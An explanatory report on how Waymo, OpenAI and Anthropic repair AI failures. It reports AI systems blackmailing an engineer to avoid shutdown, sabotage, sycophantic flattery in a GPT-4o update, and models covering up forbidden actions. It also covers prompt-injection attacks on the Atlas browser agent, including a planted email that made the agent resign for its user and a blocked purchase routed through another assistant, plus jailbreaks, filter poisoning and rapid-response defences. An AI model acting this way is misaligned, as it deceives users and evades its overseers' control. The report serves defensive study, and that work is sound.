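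The documents establish only two causes, the misplaced priority and the mistaken remote answer. The causes of the December violations are unknown. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the cars sometimes had trouble recognising the buses' signals. School Transportation News reports that in December, Waymo and the district spent four hours using two Waymo cars to record seven buses. Waymo said the exercise covered "various light patterns and conditions". Its engineers would have had less reason to collect this data if they thought priorities were the only problem, though they might have collected it as a precaution.

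If recognition was at fault, the range of situations the repair covered depended on how varied its examples were. Buses differ in model and light pattern, and cars approach them from different angles. The January 12 bus was a 2025 Thomas Built, and the January 14 bus was a 2023 International on a special-needs route. Seven buses on one day can't represent a national fleet, but they could reveal a fault that they all trigger. Waymo has said that it was reviewing what it learned, but it hasn't said which later update used the recordings. The recordings, changes in remote assistance, or both may have contributed to the improvement Waymo reports since March.

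OpenAI's first repair failed within two days because agents were searching for another way through. Ordinary traffic was varied enough to produce situations that Waymo's first repair didn't handle, even though nobody was trying to defeat it. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety researcher Philip Koopman counts at least two failed attempts at a fix. The recall filing describes only one, so his count may include a change that Waymo has not described publicly, or the reassurances it gave the district in early November.

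### Keeping cars off the road during the repair

In its November 20 letter, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had finished more thorough updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to, in an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo refused the district's request and, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database, did not say why.

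According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident they did so more safely than people (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). None of the violations had led to a collision.

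If Waymo's general statistics are right, they are an argument for keeping its cars on the road, because some passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who crash more often. But the statistics average over all of Waymo's driving, and a car with an excellent overall record can still handle one situation badly. It would be more useful to compare the share of stopped school buses that Waymo cars pass with the share that human drivers pass. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had met stopped school buses, but no public figure is precise enough for this comparison. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles. Waymo's 24 are a tiny part of that, as expected given its tiny share of the city's traffic.

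The lack of collisions is weak evidence too. Even if each pass had a 10% chance of hitting someone, 24 passes in a row would end without a collision about 8% of the time. The real risk is probably far lower, but the main reason to think so is that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working, as Waymo pointed out in its filing.

Waymo has accepted limits on its service in other cases. On April 20, 2026, an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo was still developing the final repair more than two weeks later. The company also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix in April, and again after the San Francisco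 events in May.

| Failure | Event that prompted action | Limit on service | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | Refused in November 2025 | November 5 to 17, 2025 |
| Entering floodwater on fast roads | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Still in development on May 6, 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 11 and 19, 2026, then May 18 | After the April events, then from May 19 | June 16 to 29, 2026 |

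A limit of this kind is a third option, besides waiting for an update and letting a control adapt while in use. It can take effect within hours because nobody has to know why the failure happens, only where and when. Engineers needed about five weeks to find the cause of the first school bus violations and write a fix, while the school timetable was already public. Because such a limit works whatever the cause, it would also have prevented the remote assistant's mistake at 7:55 a.m. on January 12. The drawback is that it also stops the cars from making legitimate trips.

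Waymo's choices probably differed largely because of how much service each restriction would remove. A car barred from a freeway can usually take another road, and floods are rare. The district wanted every car off the road for more than eight hours on each school day, including both rush hours. By November 20 Waymo also believed it had already repaired the fault, so it would have seen no remaining wait for a repair that the limit needed to cover. The violation on December 1 weakened that argument considerably, yet on December 5 the company still called its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

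The district's condition for ending the limit was also demanding, because no developer can guarantee that its cars will never break a traffic law. Even if the district had only required the citations to stop, Waymo would have had to stay off Austin's roads at those hours until at least the end of March, about four months. A less disruptive limit, similar to Waymo's flood restrictions, might have used map changes to keep cars away from bus stops while children were boarding. The district would have had to share its routes and keep them up to date, and a car could still have met a bus running late.

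## Retraining the model itself at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, have been more open than Waymo about how they repair failures, including some they tackled by changing the model itself. Retraining can change things that a guardrail can't, such as the tone of a model's advice or how it handles a choice that no rule covers. It can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, as happened in April 2025, when a routine update to ChatGPT introduced a failure.

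### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it favoured pleasing users over honesty. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two post-mortems, links such behaviour to safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, and notes that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

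OpenAI staff spent two days monitoring usage of the new version and feedback on it. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Counting from the start of the release, the first countermeasure came after a little over three days, and the rollback was complete after about five days.

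The fault arose in reinforcement learning, the last stage of GPT-4o's training. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Separate signals can measure whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

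A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9:

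| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once ratings count for more than a third of the total. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight to ratings would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened with its update, which combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness that had each looked beneficial individually.

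This was an early assessment, and neither post-mortem reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes. The explanation is still plausible, because people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading an answer, usually before they know whether the advice was good. OpenAI accepted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Bad feedback can also cause errors in other kinds of update, since a guardrail that stores rules from user reports, as LiSA does, may store wrong ones.

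### The testers who thought something was off

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process.

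OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against good scores on its standard tests and a successful A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

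OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. The new test should catch a repeat of the April failure before release. The change to the release rules matters more for failures that nobody has identified yet, but it depends on whether managers will delay a product that users seem to like.

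### An edit, a rollback and a new training run

The April repair gives a rare comparison of speeds within one incident:

| Repair | Time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the instructions | Less than a day after staff recognised the problem | The model's learned tendency to flatter remained |
| Restore the previous version | About 24 hours | Users lost the update's improvements as well |
| Train a corrected version | Not published | New training can introduce new faults |

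Editing the instructions is fast because the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI says the edit was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but gives no measurement of how well it worked. The rollback also needed no new training. It took a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable while they moved so much traffic.

The best available clue to how long retraining would have taken is how often OpenAI updated the model. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks. An emergency repair could be quicker, since the normal interval also includes work on less urgent improvements. But each update involves new training, testing many small adjustments separately, combining them into one model, and several more rounds of tests. A corrected model would probably have taken weeks, during which 500 million people a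 week would have kept using the flattering one.

The rollback was the right choice because the previous version behaved better. It removed everything the update had added, but not any sycophancy the older model already had. A rollback can't fix a weakness that every earlier version shares, as was the case with browser agents from the start. Developers then have to restrict the product or train a better model.

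### An attacker trained to find prompt injections

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in October 2025. The agent could read pages, click and type on a user's behalf, which exposed it to prompt injection from any page or email it opened. Within hours of the launch, people showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change how the browser behaved, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

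OpenAI tried to find such attacks before outsiders did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes a second AI model trained to attack the agent. The process runs as follows:

1. The attacker model drafts an injection, for instance an email containing instructions addressed to the agent.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which works out what the agent would do on meeting it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
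3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker according to its successes and failures, so it becomes better at finding attacks that work.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacker, giving priority to attacks that the current agent fails to resist. The new version learns to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task.
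6. OpenAI releases that version to users and continues the search.

Reinforcement learning suits this job because the attacks OpenAI worries about can take tens or hundreds of steps, and only the end result shows whether they worked. The simulator's record makes the search more efficient than a pass-or-fail result alone would. The record also gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

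In one attack the system found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human testing or outside reports. A new class of attacks found this way prompted a security update, which included a newly trained agent for all Atlas users.

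Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, this search is meant to cut the update lag to zero, but the attacker model generates its own attacks. OpenAI can also give that model techniques seen in real attacks. The process is then ordinary retraining after a failure, and the lag has already begun.

OpenAI published no success rates for attacks before and after the update, so the share of attacks it stops is unknown. OpenAI also did not say how long it took to release the update after discovering the new attacks, or how often the retrained agent wrongly ignored legitimate instructions. Its claim to have found the attacks before criminals did is hard to check, because criminals don't usually report their methods. An agent trained against one attacker may also learn to resist only that attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to people who use different ones. OpenAI does not expect ever to solve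 prompt injection completely, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning.

### Atlas after the update

Outside researchers soon found more attacks. In January 2026 the cybersecurity company Zenity told OpenAI that it had made Atlas send messages to a user's WhatsApp contacts by hiding instructions on a web page. Zenity published the work on August 5 in a study that found more than 20 flaws in AI browser tools from five companies. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) reports that Atlas had the most protections of the products tested, but that the researchers still got past them.

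It is unclear whether Zenity attacked the agent from before or after the December update, so its success doesn't prove that the retraining failed. It does reveal gaps in the wider defences. Some of the security tools around the agent worked only in English, so they didn't protect against attacks in other languages. In another experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from buying a tablet on Amazon, but the agent then sent the request to Amazon's own AI assistant, which made the purchase. Training one company's agent to resist injections doesn't protect against another company's agent that carries out any request it receives.

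OpenAI said in August that it had released an update to address the issue "earlier this year", so the update could have come anywhere from a few days to about seven months after Zenity's report. OpenAI's statement gave no success rates either.

On July 9 OpenAI announced that it would close the Atlas browser on August 9, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI moved Atlas's features to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser for the agent and a side panel for Google Chrome. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Shut Down Atlas Browser On August 9* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's view that people want AI in the browsers and apps they already use. Nothing in that account suggests that security was the reason.

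OpenAI says the protections from its update also cover browsing in the new ChatGPT app. The cloud browser adds a simpler control by having the agent ask for approval before it uses a website, though users can make approval automatic. Zenity's researchers recommended barriers that don't depend on an AI model's judgement. A barrier that prevents the agent from opening WhatsApp works against injections in any language, including ones that no attacker model has generated, but it also blocks messages the user wants the agent to send.

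### Training Claude on cases like the test

OpenAI's post does not establish how much training an agent on known attacks improves it against unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has published better evidence on a related question, from its attempts to fix a failure it calls agentic misalignment. In 2025, its researchers placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where a model could protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the later research.

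The researchers first had to find out why the model behaved this way. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or safety training might have left a gap, so that in these situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The evidence favoured the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, without the tools that an agent uses. In one test, the model also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as though it had stopped applying what it had learned about its own role.

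In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 records in which Claude declined to do wrong. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, a drop of only about a third, even though every training example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

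The results improved when the examples also included good reasons. The researchers added instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, recorded its answers, and removed the instructions before training on them. In a further dataset, the dilemma belonged to a human user, and Claude gave advice about it. The table gives sizes in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes:

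| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

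The advice data worked as well as the largest set with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though it contained only conversations and the tests required the model to use tools. Most of its benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

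Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from reasons than from actions. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them clearer or more careful, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of good reasons from that of good writing. The researchers also trained on explanations the model gives to users, with its private reasoning switched off. The results show that the model behaved better, but not that the reasons it had learned to give caused the improvement.

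### Passing the test without fixing the problem

A low score on the three tests could mean that the model had become safer in general, or only that it had learned how to behave in those scenarios. To distinguish the two, the researchers used a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve results on this assessment. The model trained on advice performed best of those compared, despite having seen far less data.

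Released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations very unlike those dilemmas, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which had not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment because the models differ in many other ways. Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, but Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because it had also trained on cases like those in the test.

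Narrow retraining can therefore lengthen the update lag for related failures. A test is a useful warning only while its results predict how the model will behave elsewhere. Once developers train on similar cases, the score improves even if the model still misbehaves in other situations, so the test no longer warns them. The next failure is then found only when someone notices it in use. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic did with its wider assessment.

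Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow failure, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. By that reasoning, OpenAI's training against specific prompt injections is reasonable if each new attack exploits a separate weakness rather than a general inability to tell a user's instructions from a stranger's. The result is also relevant to OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. Exercises in which one agent gives another an unauthorised go-ahead closely resemble the events of July, so better scores on them would be weak evidence that agents will behave well in a different kind of emergency.

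### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to match the blackmail test and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They had emphasised good mental health, for instance by showing an AI that sets boundaries and stays calm, but suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

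The researchers also made a more modest change, mentioning tools in training conversations where the model had no use for them. Combined with more varied instructions, this made the model improve slightly faster on the three tests during reinforcement learning. The change was simple to make and addressed the gap they had identified in Claude 4's training.

Later training could erase these improvements, since catastrophic forgetting can affect good conduct as well as skills. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and put each through reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout. However, that training was designed to make the model harmless, so it was a weaker test than months of training on code and mathematics would be.

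*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for models from outside Anthropic. The researchers trained models on documents explaining the values the models were meant to hold before teaching them any specific behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that misbehaviour in tests of agentic misalignment fell from 54% to 7% in the open model Qwen3-32B, and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. With a method from OpenAI, the rates were 14% and 48% respectively.

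In the same study, Li and colleagues isolated the role of explanations by training two identical models on the same preferences about cheese. They had first trained one on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second favoured affordable products in areas such as art and fashion. The examples of behaviour were identical, so the explanation must have determined how each model generalised from them. Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov helped supervise the work, so it is a useful extension of Anthropic's research but not an independent check.

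By the end of 2026, another team at Anthropic was more pessimistic about alignment training, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is a statement of research priorities and includes no experiment to support this claim, but it comes from a team that investigates misbehaviour in Anthropic's current models. The claim is compatible with the May results, in which the most obvious kind of training generalised badly and some less obvious kinds did better.

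Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Perfect scores on the blackmail test did not rule out these other kinds of failure. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would still do serious harm.

### Letting AI do the retraining

Anthropic gives no figure for how long its repair took. The main changes arrived between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, as part of a new generation of models, and much of the work was trying one dataset after another. AI can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks. For each one, it searched the literature,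 proposed a training method, tried it on a smaller model and used the scores to choose what to try next. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip.

The best methods reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers were also given up to eight hours each to devise a method. Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. If the model had started at 60%, the AI's method would have raised its score to 94% and the humans' to 68%. The humans had to commit to a method without trying it first, so the difference reflects the value of rapid trial and error more than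 the quality of the ideas.

These results look more encouraging than Anthropic's experience with the blackmail test, where training on similar cases didn't carry over. This may be because the researchers had different goals for their repairs. Chen and colleagues checked whether a repair for, say, deception held up in new settings, while Kutasov and colleagues wanted a repair for a few kinds of wrongdoing to improve the model's conduct in general. The automated researchers also had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one.

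One attempt takes half an hour, but a repair takes many attempts, followed by the tests and gradual release that any new model needs. The method also requires a benchmark for the failure. OpenAI's release process had none for sycophancy in April 2025, so the company would first have had to notice the problem and choose a way to measure it. Automation speeds up the building stage, but the long delays at OpenAI in 2026 came from detection and escalation.

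Companies are creating more such tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often turns a failure it has identified into a fixed set of tasks, which it runs on each new generation of models. Some of the tests for GPT-6.2 check whether agents attack systems outside their task and whether they carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, both of which happened during the Hugging Face break-in.

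OpenAI expected models to behave better in tests they recognise than in real use. But a recent study found that models which often reasoned about what the tester wanted were more likely to heed warnings in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a fixed test can help developers choose between two versions of a model even when it doesn't accurately predict how often either will fail.

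## Jailbreak rapid response, a filter retrained from one observed attack

A filter that screens users' requests can be retrained far more often than the large model behind it, and jailbreak rapid response relies on this. The developer accepts that some jailbreaks will get past the filter, watches for the first few, and quickly adapts the filter to block the whole class of similar attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposed this as an alternative to seeking a filter that never fails. The paper pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

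Developers have since made progress on both approaches. In 2025 Anthropic adopted rapid response as one of its safeguards against models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fixed filters have also become stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that testers attacked for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that consistently gets detailed answers to every question in a dangerous set. But in April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. The two approaches work together, since rapid response shortens the failures that a stronger filter doesn't prevent.

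### One attack turned into a thousand

The method starts with an attack that someone has already used successfully, whereas OpenAI searched for new attacks on Atlas. A language model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes new attacks that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each type of attack. Some were poor and no longer asked for anything harmful, but the copies covered different topics, so the filter could learn what the attacks had in common. A filter trained on a single attack might learn only its topic or exact wording. The researchers also supplied harmless queries so that the filter would not learn to block everything.

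Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six families of jailbreak to compare ways of using the generated attacks. After the filter adapted to a few examples from each family, they measured how often attacks of the same kind succeeded with harmful requests not in those examples. They also tested an unseen variant of each family, which might encode the request differently or place it in another kind of document. The variants represent attackers who adjust their methods after a developer blocks them.

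The filter was Llama Guard 2, a small language model made by Meta, and it protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers measured false refusals on harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

### Changing weights or changing context

The benchmark is an early direct comparison between changing a control's weights and changing only the text it works with. Peng and colleagues tested five methods, all of which used the same generated attacks:

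| Method | What changes | Attack types it has seen | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the filter | The filter's weights | Success cut more than 240-fold | Success cut more than 15-fold, the best result |
| Pattern matching | A list of text patterns to block | Success cut more than 15-fold | Much weaker than on seen types |
| Classifier on embeddings | A small separate classifier | Smaller cut | Much weaker than on seen types |
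| Retrieved examples | The filter's prompt, which gains the five most similar known attacks | Smaller cut | Held up better than patterns or embeddings |
| Defensive instruction | A reminder added to the user's request | Smaller cut | Sometimes better than on seen types |

The figures are for one observed example per family, averaged over the three models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so the third method learns which regions of meaning contain attacks.

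Pattern matching probably did well on seen attacks because attacks in one family often share a template. A pattern that matches the template catches nearly every copy, whatever the harmful request. Once a variant changes the template, the pattern no longer matches, even if the strategy is the same. Cisco's signatures have this weakness too. A fine-tuned filter can learn features that depend less on exact wording, so its performance dropped less when the wording changed.

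Fine-tuning did best largely because of the generated attacks. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the observed example, the fine-tuned filter let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over seen types and variants. With the full set of generated attacks, it let through about 1.3%. The defensive instruction started out ahead of fine-tuning but barely improved as the researchers added more attacks. A developer with one example and no way to generate more might therefore do better to change the context, at least until a retrained filter is ready. The quality of the generator mattered less than the number of attacks. Using the strongest generator instead of the weakest reduced the attacks that got past the fine-tuned filter by about 40%.

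This is weaker evidence against context-based methods in general. The filter was a small model from 2024 and was given only five retrieved examples at a time, while fine-tuning used thousands. A newer filter with room for more text, or with written rules instead of examples, might have come closer to fine-tuning.

The difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction also matters because attackers can try again. Suppose an attack used to work half the time. An attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success after a 240-fold reduction, but only about 20 after a 15-fold reduction. An automated attacker could make 20 attempts quickly unless the developer suspended the account.

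### What harmless users lose

All five methods made the models refuse more harmless queries, by a margin that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. Fine-tuning increased refusals the least, partly because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate steady. But the filter had also trained on harmless WildChat queries, so it may have learned to recognize WildChat, as the researchers acknowledge. Most everyday chat is also far from dangerous subjects, which makes it an easy test.

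Legitimate questions that resemble forbidden ones are a harder test. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that when the company tried the method on its own filters, false refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce the problem, but the report doesn't test this.

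### Noticing the first attack

The benchmark assumes that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. A second model judged every answer, so no successful jailbreak went unnoticed. Developers miss some jailbreaks in practice, and Peng and colleagues list detection first among the conditions for deploying rapid response.

In May 2025 Anthropic planned to look for jailbreaks with slower, more powerful classifiers that read conversations afterwards. By February 2026 it had given this less priority because, as it wrote in a risk report that month, it had not found the monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". It did not abandon the technique, since it later listed offline monitoring among the safeguards for a newer model. Still, Anthropic had trouble making use of the detection step that the benchmark assumes.

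Anthropic has relied more on people who report what they find. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak that defeats its weapons filters, and between May 2025 and February 2026 more than 100 people a month were actively looking for one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government testers produced by automatically refining a weaker one, and that the company used to improve its safeguards.

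Rewards of this kind work best under a condition Peng and colleagues identified, that most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its upgraded filters. Its investigators had found none in private forums either, but the company admitted that they might not have reached the places where people share them.

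Sometimes the gap exists because a filter isn't running, even without a new attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Retraining a filter can't improve protection on traffic it never processes. OpenAI's monitors had a similar gap before the Hugging Face break-in.

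Automatic detection may find some attacks that nobody reports. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector every week on its own judgements of new queries, without further human labels, reduced the share of attacks it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless queries.

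The weekly method worked because most human-written jailbreaks changed gradually, so a detector could recognise this week's attacks from last week's. It fails on a completely new attack, which the detector labels as harmless and then learns to ignore. Piet and colleagues built a second monitor for these cases. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this monitor missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. It could supply the first example that rapid response needs. However, they tested both systems only against attackers who were not trying to evade them.

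Retraining a filter on attackers' own material also gives them a way to influence it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who corrupt 1% of the training data can make a retrained filter block harmless queries of a chosen kind or miss harmful ones. Developers therefore have to check reported attacks and the copies made from them before training, which takes some of the time that rapid response is supposed to save.

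### Hours to train, days to release

Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a defence needs, but did not measure how long it takes to deploy. They did not time attack generation, training or testing, and they had no customers waiting for a new version.

Anthropic reports that creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could add days. If deployment takes three days, creation and evaluation together account for less than 4% of the repair time, so faster training would make almost no difference. The company expected adjustments to its classifiers to take 1 to 10 days in many cases, and entirely new defences to take weeks or months.

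Anthropic also tested how well such an update would work. It took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier filter and split them by date. It then trained a filter on generated variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, so the update stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because the later attacks came from people who had kept developing their methods. However, those people were attacking the old filter and had no reason to look for gaps in the new one.

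Anthropic's February 2026 risk report states that jailbreaks found through rewards and outside testing "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The company had fixed all but the most recent, but it published no repair times and gave no reason for the delay. One possible cause is that, before deploying a significant change, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, in which outsiders try to break the new filter for a reward. The bounty takes time, but it is a sensible precaution because a hurried update can easily open new gaps.

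By autumn Anthropic had automated some of this attack testing. It compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Those bounties covered three generations of production filters in under five months, which suggests the company was replacing them about every two months. Automated testing could make each replacement faster to approve.

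### Three weeks in June

The best-documented use of a retrained filter against a reported jailbreak involved computer security. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards meant to keep the public from using those abilities. Within days, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

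According to CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, the first time it had used export controls in this way. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the order on June 30, and the model returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

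The 99% figure is for the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants of it. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning stopped 99.6% of seen attack types but 93.6% of unseen variants, so the retrained filter may well stop a smaller share of variants too.

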